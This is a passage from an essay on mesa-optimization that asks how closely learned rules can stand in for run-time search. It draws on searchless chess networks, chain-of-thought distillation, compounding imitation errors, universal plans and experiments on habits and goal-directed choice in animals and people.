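A simple design supports the reply. If there are 30 moves and 30 answers to each, a wide enough network could evaluate all 900 resulting positions at once. Five rounds of pairwise comparison would then find the opponent's best answer to every move, and five more would find the best move. This is a real search, and the comparisons need only about ten stages. Fixed depth limits how many steps a network can run in sequence, but a wide network can still compare many options at each step. The design needs a very wide network, though, and training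 might never produce it.

In the discussion of the essay *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a reader cited a 2022 experiment in which a 12-layer transformer received solved examples of a new problem and predicted further answers. Its accuracy closely matched that of a small network trained on the same examples with 5,000 steps of gradient descent. Twelve layers cannot carry out 5,000 steps in sequence, so the transformer must have reached similar results in fewer sequential steps. One of the essay's authors considered the evidence inconclusive on whether such networks run gradient descent.

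The depth limit also applies only to a single forward pass. A language model reads its own earlier output, so a 50-layer model that writes 2,000 words, at one pass per word, runs 100,000 layers in sequence. Millidge acknowledged that a search could form across passes. Developers now train language models to reason at length before answering, so the fixed-depth argument is a poor guide to what these models can do over a whole answer.

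### Candidate measures

Saying that optimization comes in degrees explains little if every system has some of it and nobody can say how much. There may not even be a single scale. A reader of DragonGod's essay objected that amortization is one of the tools of optimization, and cited MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans using learned components. In the table of sampled answers, too, developers can both train the model more and raise n, so more of one doesn't require less of the other.

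The amount of computation is an obvious measure of how much a system optimizes. Suppose a network takes an hour to train and 0.4 milliseconds to handle a batch of problems, as in the earlier example from Amos. Run time accounts for about a ten-millionth of all the computation after one batch and half of it after nine million, although the network hasn't changed. Counting only run-time computation avoids this, but then an inefficient search would count as more of an optimizer than an efficient one that finds the same answer.

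One could also count halvings of the set of candidates, as Hubinger and colleagues do, but separately for each part of a system. If a chess policy narrows 32 legal moves to 4 and a search picks one of those, the policy has contributed three halvings and the search two. But the search might have found the same move among all 32 without the policy, so the division of credit depends on which part went first. Halvings also differ in importance. The search's two halvings decide the game if three of the last four moves lose, but they gain nothing if all four are equally good.

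*Clarifying mesa-optimization* considers long-term planning the most dangerous part of mesa-optimization, so the measure closest to its concerns is how far ahead a system plans. This measure is difficult to apply to rules. Each correction from u = −0.618x is the first step of an optimal plan of infinite length, but the controller computes it without looking ahead.

The most practical candidate is the share of performance lost when someone removes the run-time computation. That loss depends on what replaces the computation. A tic-tac-toe program that moves at random instead of searching the tree will often lose, but one that uses the table of 627 answers plays as well as before. The loss also depends on the situation. If an engineer replaces the boat's solver with u = −0.618x, performance is unchanged at R = 1, but the cost more than quadruples at R = 100. The solver was doing the same kind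 of work in both cases, so the loss measures how well the stored rule fits the situation.

A small loss may also mean that a system uses its computation badly. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested language models on difficult mathematics problems after different amounts of reasoning. More reasoning did not consistently improve the answers, especially on complex problems, and a majority vote among answers based on less reasoning could do better. Removing computation from such a model might reduce its accuracy only slightly, even if it had been comparing alternatives throughout. The test also requires knowing which computation to remove. A developer can set n to 1, but perhaps no one knows which weights to switch off within a single network.

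Psychologists face a similar problem with habits. *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* describes the standard account, in which a goal-directed system and a habit system both influence each response, and their relative weights determine which kind of response it is. A weight between 0 and 1 would be a convenient measure of how goal-directed a response is. But Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, used a two-stage decision task to test whether the systems are instead nested, with a goal-directed process choosing among single actions and habitual sequences. If they are nested, a habitual first action should tend to be followed by a habitual second action, and the results supported this account.

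*On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* gives the example of a regular tea drinker who chooses "make tea" as a single action and then puts in the teabag, adds the water and pours without choosing each step. A weight of one half could equally describe this person or someone who starts making tea out of habit at four o'clock every day and then thinks carefully about each step.

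## How closely a rule can match the search it replaces

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues wrote that games such as chess, shogi and Go were arguably adequately solvable only by a program that searches as it plays. A footnote added the condition "assuming reasonable computational constraints". Several groups have now measured how well strong chess networks play without a tree search around them, which is easier than determining whether the networks search internally.

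### A chess network trained on an engine's judgements

The largest experiment of this kind is in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. DeepMind researchers took 10 million human chess games from Lichess and removed duplicate positions, which left about 530 million. For every legal move in each position, they gave the engine Stockfish 16 a twentieth of a second to estimate the chance of winning. The resulting 15.3 billion labels would have taken a single machine 24 years to compute. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the labels.

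The network receives a position and one legal move, and gives a probability for each of 128 equal bins covering winning chances from 0% to 100%. The surrounding program averages these into a single predicted chance of winning. It repeats this for every legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction. It therefore compares cached values, like the tic-tac-toe program that looks up six numbers, and never generates an opponent's reply. Researchers call such chess programs "searchless".

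Memorization can't explain much of the result. About 15% of the test positions also appeared in the training data, mostly from the first few moves of a game, but only 1.3% of the starting positions in a set of 10,000 puzzles did. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move in the sequence was right. The network solved 95.4% of the puzzles, and Stockfish solved 99.8%.

In a tournament among programs, the network had an Elo rating of 2299 and its teacher had 2711. The Elo system converts a difference in ratings, D, into the weaker side's expected score per game:

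E = 1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

A win counts as 1 point and a draw as ½. With D = 412, E is 0.085, so the network should score about 8.5 points in 100 games against its teacher.

The teacher, Stockfish, played below its full strength because it had to spend a twentieth of a second on every legal move, including the hopeless ones. When it could divide roughly the same total time, about 1.5 seconds per position, among moves as it normally would, its rating rose to 2935. The network's expected score against that version is 2.5%.

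On Lichess, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans, but only 2299 against other programs. The researchers used the 2299 figure to set the rating scale for their tournament, so the two ratings of 2299 are a single measurement. They offered three possible reasons for the difference. Humans usually resign lost positions, whereas programs play on. Humans and programs seldom play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which a program is more likely to punish. Chess masters who studied its games found that most of its losses to programs resulted from a single blunder in the game.

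Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer to call the best searchless networks "master" strength. No one has evaluated these networks in slow games, where a human has time to calculate. According to Miłosz and colleagues, the only reported games against people outside online play were five exhibition games. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a Leela network playing from its policy alone won all five against an opponent rated above 2100.

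### The same network with and without a tree

A comparison between the DeepMind network and Stockfish mixes the effect of search with differences in training. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero allow a cleaner comparison because the same network can play with or without a tree search. The program can play the move with the highest policy probability, or it can use the value output to evaluate the position after each legal move and play the move that leads to the best one. In a third version, it runs a tree search of 400 simulations, each of which extends the tree by one line.

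| Program | Policy only | Best value after one move | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search adds 566 Elo points to Leela's policy and 440 to its values, so against the full program the policy alone would score 3.7% and the values alone 7.4%. For AlphaZero, the figures are 1.8% and 6.0%. Both programs were trained on the results of search, but search still makes them much stronger.

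Leela using its values without tree search is only 52 Elo points below AlphaZero with tree search, for an expected score of 43%. A good enough rule can nearly match a search that uses a weaker network, so search is sure to beat rules only when the rest of the program is held fixed.

The time saved depends on the kind of rule. In the DeepMind tests, Leela's policy took 4.3 milliseconds per move and its tree search took 116. The version that compares values after one move took 117 milliseconds because the test program evaluated the legal moves one after another. In that set-up it saved no time over the tree search and was 440 points weaker.

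### Which answers to copy

A search produces value estimates as well as a move, and the DeepMind researchers tested how much it matters which of these a network learns. They trained networks of 9 million parameters to predict the value of each legal move, the value of the position, or only the best move. All three learned from the same million games in the first comparison and from 40 million labels each in the second. The ratings in each column below are relative to the network that predicts only the best move.

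| Network learned to predict | Same games | Same number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each legal move | +492 | +252 |
| Value of the position | +257 | +264 |
| Best move only | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, the network trained on move values (top row) does much better than the others, but it also had roughly thirty times as much data. A million games yield 1.6 billion move values and only about 55 million positions. When the amount of data is equal, its advantage over the network trained on position values disappears.

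The network that copies moves stays about 250 points behind in both comparisons, probably because its labels identify the best move but not how the others compare. The researchers suspected that training on a full distribution over moves would close most of the gap, but did not test this. Leela's policy learns from such a distribution, the share of visits each move receives in its tree search.

Giving Stockfish more time to label the training data didn't improve the small network. Its puzzle accuracy was 83.3% when Stockfish had half a second per move and 84.0% when it had a twentieth of a second, and intermediate times gave similar results. At that size, the network's capacity seems to be the limit. A network of 270 million parameters might benefit more from better labels, but labelling its training data at half a second per move would take ten times as long as the original labelling.

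### Won games and long combinations

The DeepMind network sometimes failed to win from completely winning positions. Its training labels gave a 100% chance of winning to any move that forces checkmate, however many moves the mate takes. The labels were also sorted into 128 bins, and the top bin covered every chance above 99.2%. Training therefore did not teach the network to rank one winning move above another. In one game the 9-million-parameter version chose a mate in five over a mate in three. This would have been harmless if it had carried out the longer mate, but it stored no plan between moves and could switch to a different winning idea on the next move. Each extra move added a small chance of a blunder, and the network occasionally drew or even lost.

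A tree search avoids this problem when it can reach the end of the game, because it generates the mating lines and can choose a shorter one. A rule could also avoid it if the labels discounted later wins, as Q-learning does with γ. With a discount factor of 0.99 per move, a mate in three would be worth 0.970 and a mate in five 0.951. The researchers instead had their program consult Stockfish whenever its five best moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%. If Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked first. The system that played on Lichess therefore used some search, but only in positions that were almost won.

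Long combinations are a more basic difficulty. Miłosz and colleagues tested a strong Leela network without search on positions in which one side can force mate. They counted a position as solved only if the network's preferred move kept the forced mate at every step.

| Forced mate in | Solved | Implied success on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
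| 4 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

The last column comes from dividing each figure by the one above it. This assumes that a mate in five becomes a typical mate in four once the first move is right, and so on, which is only roughly true. On that assumption, the decline comes mainly from the first move getting harder for the network to find as the mate gets further away. If every move were equally hard, a player who found each one 98.9% of the time would still complete 94.6% of mates in five. A search would look further ahead when the mate is more distant.

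When Miłosz and colleagues trained the network further on puzzles alone, its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by about 260 points and it scored only 22% against the version from before this training. High puzzle accuracy is weak evidence that a rule has replaced a search, because a puzzle always has a winning combination to find and most positions in a game do not.

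### Stronger networks since 2024

Later networks play better without search and need far less computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer with 191 million parameters that represents each of the 64 squares separately and adapts its attention to how pieces move. It learned from games that an earlier Leela network played against itself using tree search. The ratings in the table are set relative to the DeepMind network's rating of 2299.

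| Program | Elo | Puzzles solved | Billions of operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind network, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Chessformer, policy only | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Chessformer, best value after one move | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 |

The policy is 75 points stronger than the DeepMind network and uses about a fifty-sixth of the computation, so part of the apparent limit on searchless play in 2024 came from the DeepMind network's design. If ratings from the two tournaments are comparable, the value version would score about 20% against DeepMind's original teacher, compared with 8.5% for DeepMind's network.

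The same improvement also helps programs that search. Monroe and colleagues found that the new network added more than 100 points to Leela with its tree search, and Leela then won several online tournaments against fields that included Stockfish. Because a better rule improves play with or without search, it need not narrow the gap between the two. On the scale that testers use for engines at slower speeds, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela in April 2026. These ratings come from a different pool of players, so subtracting 2466 from them would not measure the gap.

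Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve this network's play without search by training it specifically for that. They argue that imitating a search is the wrong preparation, for two reasons. Each move's share of visits in the search tree is only a rough guide to which move is best for a player who will not search afterwards. The training games also came from a stronger, searching player, so they contain different positions from those the policy reaches on its own. They therefore had the policy play against itself and learn from the results.

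After 2,000 training steps, the best version had gained 17 points, with a margin of error of 8, and scored 52% against the original. Miłosz and colleagues warn that this was the best of many settings, so luck may account for part of the gain. A small adjustment is therefore unlikely to remove the deficit, although a much longer training run might do more.

"Searchless" also covers programs that make very different numbers of comparisons. The program around a single-pass policy makes none, while one that evaluates the position after every legal move makes about thirty. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) presents another type, a model called DiffuSearch that solves hard puzzles without explicit search. Miłosz and colleagues describe such methods as replacing a tree search with a fixed procedure. The more work that procedure does at run time, the less its strength shows about what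 rules can do.

### The exchange rate between training and search

Training and search can both make a game-playing program stronger. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how much of one can replace the other. He trained many AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex on small boards and varied how much each searched. A program trained with ten times as much computation needed about fifteen times less at run time to play equally well. This trade-off held until the program made only one evaluation per move, which left no search to remove.

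The rate makes it possible to work out the cheapest way to reach a given strength. Let T be the computation used in training, n the number of moves the program will ever play, and c the computation per move. Jones's rate means that c is proportional to T^(−1.2), because 10^1.2 is about 16. The total is then

T + n·k·T^(−1.2)

where k depends on the strength required. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives n·c = T/1.2. The cheapest program therefore uses about 83 units of computation in all its play for every 100 in training. A program built for one match should search a lot and train little. For one that will play billions of games, the balance moves toward training, until search has shrunk to a single evaluation.

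This explains why a developer might choose a rule even where search is stronger, but the rate comes from one simple game on small boards. Chess results allow only partial comparisons. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* reports that Leela gains 566 points from 400 simulations, or about 65 for each doubling of the search. In *CHSM8* (2026), the network ChessLFM gains about 310 points from its own search but takes 30 times as long per move, which is about 63 points for each doubling of the time. These averages are close, though the gain from a doubling usually shrinks as a search grows.

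*CHSM8* also includes a case in which training more than made up for the lack of search. Two networks trained on game records, using one forward pass per move, stayed 50 to 70 points ahead of ChessLFM even when ChessLFM searched.

### Written reasoning in language models

A language model can answer a question immediately or write out intermediate steps first. The steps are extra computation at run time. They may include search, as when a model tries one method, rejects it and tries another, or they may be a single calculation carried out in order.

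*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues at Google, 2022) showed that a language model can solve more problems when worked examples prompt it to write out steps. On a set of school mathematics problems, the largest model tested solved about 18% when it answered directly and 57% when it wrote out steps. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) found that larger reasoning budgets still improved the accuracy of models from 2025 on difficult science questions.

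Length alone does not make a model's answers more accurate. Hägele and colleagues asked each model the same question many times and compared its longer answers with its shorter ones. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but the mistakes in the longer answers varied more from one attempt to the next. A long answer can come from a model checking its work or from reasoning that has gone wrong.

In the more common of the two procedures called "distilling reasoning", a small model learns to reproduce the written reasoning of a large one. DeepSeek did this in 2025 with its model R1. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning solved 72.6% of problems from a mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% for a similar model that had learned by trial and error. The small model still reasons step by step at run time, but each step takes less compute than it would in the large model.

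The other procedure trains a model to give the answer without the steps, which is closer to replacing a search with a rule. Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber did this in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) by deleting the written steps a few at a time during training. A small model, GPT-2, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy and no working. Ordinary training on questions and answers failed beyond four digits. The steps were thus necessary for learning the method, but not for using it afterwards. (The model still produces its answer one piece at a time, so it makes many forward passes even without working.)

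Distillation does not always succeed. *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), from researchers at Meta, reports that models could absorb several methods of careful prompting, such as rewriting a question before answering it, but not step-by-step reasoning on mathematics problems. Multiplication uses the same procedure for every pair of numbers, but word problems need different steps each time. Hubinger and colleagues' model suggests that run-time optimization is most useful for tasks that vary in this way.

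In chess, playing in one pass beats written reasoning, the reverse of the usual pattern. As of April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported no known language model that played competition-level chess by reasoning in words, although a 191-million-parameter network can play at master strength in one pass. Extra steps at run time help only if they are good. A few hundred words can describe only a handful of variations, and one mistake about where a piece stands can make the rest of the analysis worthless.

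### Errors over many steps

A rule that almost always agrees with a search can still produce much worse results over a long task. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analyzed this in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a learner copies an expert and errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. The task has T steps, and each bad step adds 1 to the loss. After its first mistake, the learner may be in a situation the training data never covered, and in the worst case it keeps making mistakes until the end.

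The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε. A mistake at the first step can spoil T steps, one at the second can spoil T − 1, and so on. The expected cost is therefore at most

ε·[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε·T(T + 1)/2

which is never more than εT². If the learner could always recover at once, the cost would be only εT. The table uses ε = 0.001, which means that the learner disagrees with the expert once in a thousand steps.

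| Steps (T) | Bad steps if it recovers at once | Bad steps if it never recovers | The bound εT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

A rule that matches the search at a given rate on training data may go wrong on one step in a thousand or on over a third of steps, depending on what happens after a mistake. A developer therefore can't tell from that rate which to expect.

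In the boat example, small errors in the rule don't build up without limit. If an approximate rule misses the best correction by up to 0.1 at every step, the error remaining after each step is 38.2% of the old one plus at most 0.1. If the error starts at zero, it never exceeds 0.1/0.618, or about 0.16. The same effect helped when Karg and Lucia's small networks replaced thousands of regions.

Occasional errors matter much more in chess against a strong opponent. A program that makes a losing blunder on 1% of its moves will blunder at least once in about a third of 40-move games. Humans overlook some of those blunders, which may help explain why the DeepMind network's rating is higher against them.

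A learner can reduce the problem by training on situations it reaches itself. In DAgger, a method proposed by Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell in 2011, the learner acts, the expert labels the resulting situations, and the learner adds them to its training data. If the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes, the expected cost then grows in proportion to T instead of T². This is practical when the expert is a search program that can label any position. Self-play serves a similar purpose for the chess policy of Miłosz and colleagues, but the small gain suggests that unfamiliar positions were not the policy's main weakness.

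### A network trained to imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues studied the accumulation of errors in a case where the teacher is literally an optimization algorithm. The task was to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function:

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

Here x is a list of numbers, b is the location of the minimum, and the matrix A determines how steeply the bowl rises in each direction. The bowl curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, so from most points the steepest way down does not lead straight to the bottom.

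Hägele and colleagues ran a hand-written optimizer from many random starting points. At each step, it moved a fixed distance in the steepest downhill direction. They recorded each point and the step that followed as text, then trained transformers of several sizes to predict the step from the point. The training data contained only points from the optimizer's paths. In the test, each transformer started from a new point and followed its own predictions.

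To analyze the results, they divided the error into *bias*, which is how far the average outcome lies from the right one, and *variance*, which is how much the outcomes differ among themselves:

error = bias² + variance

They call the share of the error that comes from variance *incoherence*. Suppose the right answer is 0, and a small model gives 1, 3, 1 and 3 in four runs. The average is 2, so the squared bias is 4, the variance is 1, and the incoherence is 1/5, or 20%. If a larger model gives −0.5, 1.5, −0.5 and 1.5, the squared bias is 0.25 and the variance is still 1. The total error falls from 5 to 1.25, but the incoherence rises to 80%.

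The trained transformers followed this pattern. Larger ones predicted individual steps better and ended closer to the minimum, but bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. Incoherence rose during a run at every model size. The smallest models eventually could no longer follow the path and stopped making progress, which limited how much their outcomes could vary. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

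They describe the experiment as an attempt to train a model to implement a mesa-optimizer, which is a generous use of the term. The teacher calculates each step from the slope, and the transformer learns a mapping from points to steps, so neither has to compare alternatives. On the strict view, the result may be a rule distilled from another rule, while on the results view, a transformer that reliably reaches the bottom is an optimizer whatever it computes. They also trained the transformers only on the teacher's path, the situation Ross and Bagnell analyzed, which may cause some of the rising error. Labelling points from the transformers' own paths would show how much.

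Search may help when it combines several attempts, because averaging reduces variance, the kind of error that the larger transformers mostly made. Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from the language model o4-mini to the same science questions. Variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of answers averaged, while bias did not change. But this method works only when a system can repeat its attempts, and many actions in the world are hard to undo.

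### A plan for every situation

The accuracy problem would disappear if a rule stored the right action for every situation. Chess players have such a rule for endgames, in tables that give the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns. In a widely used format, the files for up to five pieces take about a gigabyte, those for six another 150 gigabytes, and those for seven another 17 terabytes. Each additional piece multiplies the size by more than a hundred, and a game starts with 32. A table for the whole game would have to cover about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions.

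Artificial intelligence researchers argued about such tables in the late 1980s, after Marcel Schoppers proposed *universal plans* in 1987. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* defines a universal plan as a function from states to operators, or possible actions, which makes it a policy. An ordinary planner prepares a sequence of actions in advance, whereas a system with a universal plan checks the current state after every step and takes the action the plan prescribes for that state.

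Ginsberg (1989) objected in *Universal Planning* that even if preparing the plan took no work, the plan's size must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain. An agent therefore has to "look, to think, and only then to leap", doing some of its reasoning at run time.

Almost every possible plan needs nearly as much space as a full table listing an action for each situation. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts describe a situation and the agent has two possible actions. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, situations, and the table needs one bit for each, so there are 2 to the power 1,048,576 different plans. There are fewer than 2 to the power 1,000,000 programs shorter than a million bits, so they can represent fewer than one plan in 2⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶. With 40 facts, the table takes about 137 gigabytes, and with 100 it would be far too large for any computer.

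However, the count covers every possible plan, including those that assign actions at random. According to *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (2000), Schoppers based much of his defence on the structure of real planning problems. The regulator is an extreme example of such structure, since its rule is a single multiplication. Schoppers called his reply "In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches", and a cache can be useful even if it is incomplete.

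David Chapman's reply to Ginsberg, *Penguins Can Make Cake*, describes Blockhead, a working program that reacts to its surroundings and efficiently solves a problem Ginsberg had called infeasible for universal plans. Blockhead shows that Ginsberg's general claim is a poor guide to whether a particular task is feasible, though one program can't refute the claim itself.

The participants also disagreed about how exact a plan had to be. Ginsberg understood Schoppers to be promising an exact plan, while other researchers, including Philip Agre and Chapman, accepted that a plan could only be approximate. The DeepMind chess network now gives some idea of what an approximation can achieve. At four bytes per parameter, it takes up about 1.1 gigabytes, roughly a thousandth of the space of its training labels, and it recommends a move in any legal position. This is much better than one would expect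 from the counting argument for a typical plan. But it is not the exact plan that Ginsberg thought impractical, and an opponent that spends a second and a half on each move would beat it in nearly every game.

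## What happens when the goal or the situation changes

Suppose two people playing tic-tac-toe agree that three in a row now loses. The tree-searching program only has to swap the scores it assigns to wins and losses to play the new game perfectly. A program that plays from the table of 627 moves will keep completing lines. Both programs made the same moves until the rules changed, so nobody could have distinguished them by studying their earlier games.

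A chess engine would fall between them after a similar change. Its search would apply the new scores wherever a line of play reached the end of the game, but its learned evaluations would still favour positions that were good under the old rules.

### Three kinds of change

When a choice takes a single step, a direct optimizer maximizes a score of the form

J(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · U(s′)

U is the objective, and U(s′) is the value of ending in situation s′. P describes the *dynamics*, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ by taking action a in situation s. The sum runs over every s′ that could follow. A change can affect U, P, or the system's ability to recognize s.

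Two couriers drive from a depot to a hospital every day. One plans a route on a map each morning, and the other has memorized the turns. If the parcels now have to go to a school, the goal U has changed. The first courier can plan a route to the school, but the second courier's memorized turns still lead to the hospital because they contain no separate destination to replace.

If a bridge closes, P changes. The planner finds a detour if the map shows the closure. With an old map, the planner drives to the bridge and gets stuck, like the other courier.

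If builders cover the church where the memorized route turns left, the courier who relies on memory may miss the turn or take it at a different church, even though the destination and the roads haven't changed. A planner who navigates by the same church can make the same mistake, because their map is little help if they are wrong about where they are.

Search therefore has its clearest advantage when the objective changes. When the dynamics change, its advantage depends on an accurate model, and when the inputs are unfamiliar, it may have no advantage. A rule can also handle any change its makers allowed for, as the regulator does when its formula takes the penalty on corrections as an input.

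### Making a food unattractive

Psychologists can change what an animal wants without changing anything else. The standard method is *outcome devaluation*, which Adams and Dickinson developed with rats and de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets unattractive while the rats are away from the lever, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the pellets with a drug that causes nausea. Afterward, the rats can press the lever again, but it no longer delivers pellets.

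Withholding the pellets prevents a rat from learning, by tasting one, that pressing now produces something unpleasant. If the rat presses less anyway, it must have combined two facts it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant. A cached value for pressing, like those in Q-learning, would stay as high as before, because the rat has not pressed the lever since the pellets became unpleasant.

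Rats press less for the devalued food after moderate training, but keep pressing after extensive training. Psychologists call behaviour that persists in this way a *habit*, and explain it as a learned link from a situation to a response, in which the food plays no part. On this account, repetition turns a choice that depended on its outcome into a rule.

An experiment in *Stimulus control of habits* fits the account well. While pressing produced no pellets, rats that had become averse to sucrose pellets pressed as much as other rats. They pressed less only after pressing produced pellets again and they experienced the result, which is how a cached value changes.

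According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, however, many devaluation studies found that actions did not become habitual even after extensive training. These include a classic study in which rats learned two actions for two different foods.

### Habits in people

The effect of overtraining has been hard to reproduce in people. Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 2009 with 31 participants, who pressed keys to earn two snacks when certain patterns appeared on a screen. Participants practiced for either one day or three, then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed to them. The one-day group pressed less for that snack afterward, while the three-day group kept pressing.

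Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to create habits through extra practice and failed each time. Two of the attempts repeated Tricomi's task. In another, 74 students learned to press a pedal to avoid an unpleasant shock to the wrist, with 6 practice trials for one group and 99 for the other. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. The students who had practiced more were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist.

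Two later teams, led by Pool and by Gera, also found that extra practice made no difference in Tricomi's task. But most participants in both groups kept responding for the devalued snack, so the teams concluded that one day of practice was enough to form a habit.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that for many participants the snack had not lost its value. Participants knew nobody would make them eat what they earned, and some may have wanted it for later. In a new experiment with 107 participants, they used money instead of snacks, so the devalued outcome meant a loss. Extra practice again made no difference, and most participants now adjusted to the change. Those who had misunderstood the instructions were more likely to keep responding after the change. A reanalysis of the two earlier teams' data also linked persistence to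 weak devaluation.

This explanation seems better than the idea of an instant habit, but it also reveals a weakness in the test, which can't distinguish someone with a habit from someone who plans carefully but still wants the snack. Behavior that persists after a supposed change of objective is evidence of a rule only if the objective really changed for the person or system making the choice.

A related test, *contingency degradation*, changes the dynamics instead, so that responding prevents a reward it used to produce. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) found in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that this test did not reveal habits in people either.

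Experiments that use time pressure have given better results. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which participants learned to press a different key for each of four pictures. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days and the other for about 40 trials. Both groups then learned that the keys for two of the pictures had switched. When they had to respond very quickly, the group with more practice pressed the old keys more often. With more than 600 milliseconds to respond, the groups did not differ. The old rule had survived alongside the new instruction and produced an answer sooner.

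Time pressure may not reveal a rule in every kind of test. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) gave two groups the same 1,440 training trials over six days, then tested both under time pressure. One group had to withhold a response whose outcome had lost its value, and the other had to switch to a different response. The two tests gave different results, so whether a test shows that someone follows a rule can depend on whether the change calls for a new action or no action.

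### Choices in two steps

Devaluation changes an outcome's value once, but the task in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) changes the chances of reward throughout. A participant first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a blue screen 70% of the time and a red one 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers another choice between two symbols, each with its own slowly changing chance of paying money.

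The informative trials are those with an unusual result. Suppose both screens seem to be worth 0.5. The participant chooses A, lands on the red screen against the odds, and wins. The estimate for red rises to 0.7. A person who plans with the known probabilities now calculates

A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

and switches to B, which leads to red more often. A person who relies on a cached value for each symbol has just seen A lead to a reward, so A's value goes up and B's does not. That person chooses A again. The same win therefore pushes the two strategies in opposite directions.

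The 17 participants, who each made about 200 such pairs of choices, showed both effects. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixed the two strategies, the median weight was 61% on cached values and 39% on planning. Activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region that standard theories linked to cached values, also reflected both strategies, in proportions that matched people's choices. Daw and colleagues took this as evidence against a fully separate system for cached values.

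The figures do not measure how much people plan in general. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that planning brought little extra reward in the original task, so participants may have planned less because it was not worth the effort.

### Stored predictions of future states

A system can respond immediately to a new objective without searching. Instead of storing how good a situation is, it stores which situations tend to follow. Researchers call this a *successor representation*. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives a formula, originally from Peter Dayan, that amounts to

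V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · R(s′)

M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′ starting from s, with later visits counting for less, and R(s′) is the reward in s′. Learning M takes experience, but once a system has it, it can calculate the value of each state under new rewards using only multiplication and addition. *Reward Bases* describes this as instantaneous revaluation.

An experiment in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* distinguishes this method from planning. In a version with rooms, A1 leads to A2 and then to A3, which gives a reward of 10. B1 leads to B2 and then to B3, which gives a reward of 1. A participant learns both sequences and would prefer to start in A1. The experimenter then changes something and lets the participant see the sequences only from A2 and B2 onward. Finally, the participant chooses between A1 and B1.

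In one condition the rewards swap, so A3 pays 1 and B3 pays 10. In the other, the rewards stay the same but the connections swap, so A2 leads to B3 and B2 leads to A3. Either way, B1 is now the better start.

| Method | After the rewards swap | After the connections swap |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with an updated model | B1 | B1 |
| Stored predictions of states | B1 | A1 (wrong) |
| Stored values | A1 (wrong) | A1 (wrong) |

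Stored predictions fail in the last column because M still connects A1 with A3. The participant has not returned to A1 since the change, so nothing has updated that entry. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports that people also have difficulty when the connections change.

M also describes only where the old policy leads. If a reward of 100 appears in a side room that the old policy never enters, M's entry for that room is zero, so the reward has no effect on the choice.

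Passing a devaluation test is therefore weaker evidence of search than it seems. A rat that has stored the prediction that pressing a lever leads to pellets could press less once the pellets are devalued, without simulating anything at the time. Changing both the rewards and the dynamics can distinguish the methods better than changing only one.

### A lander that follows rules

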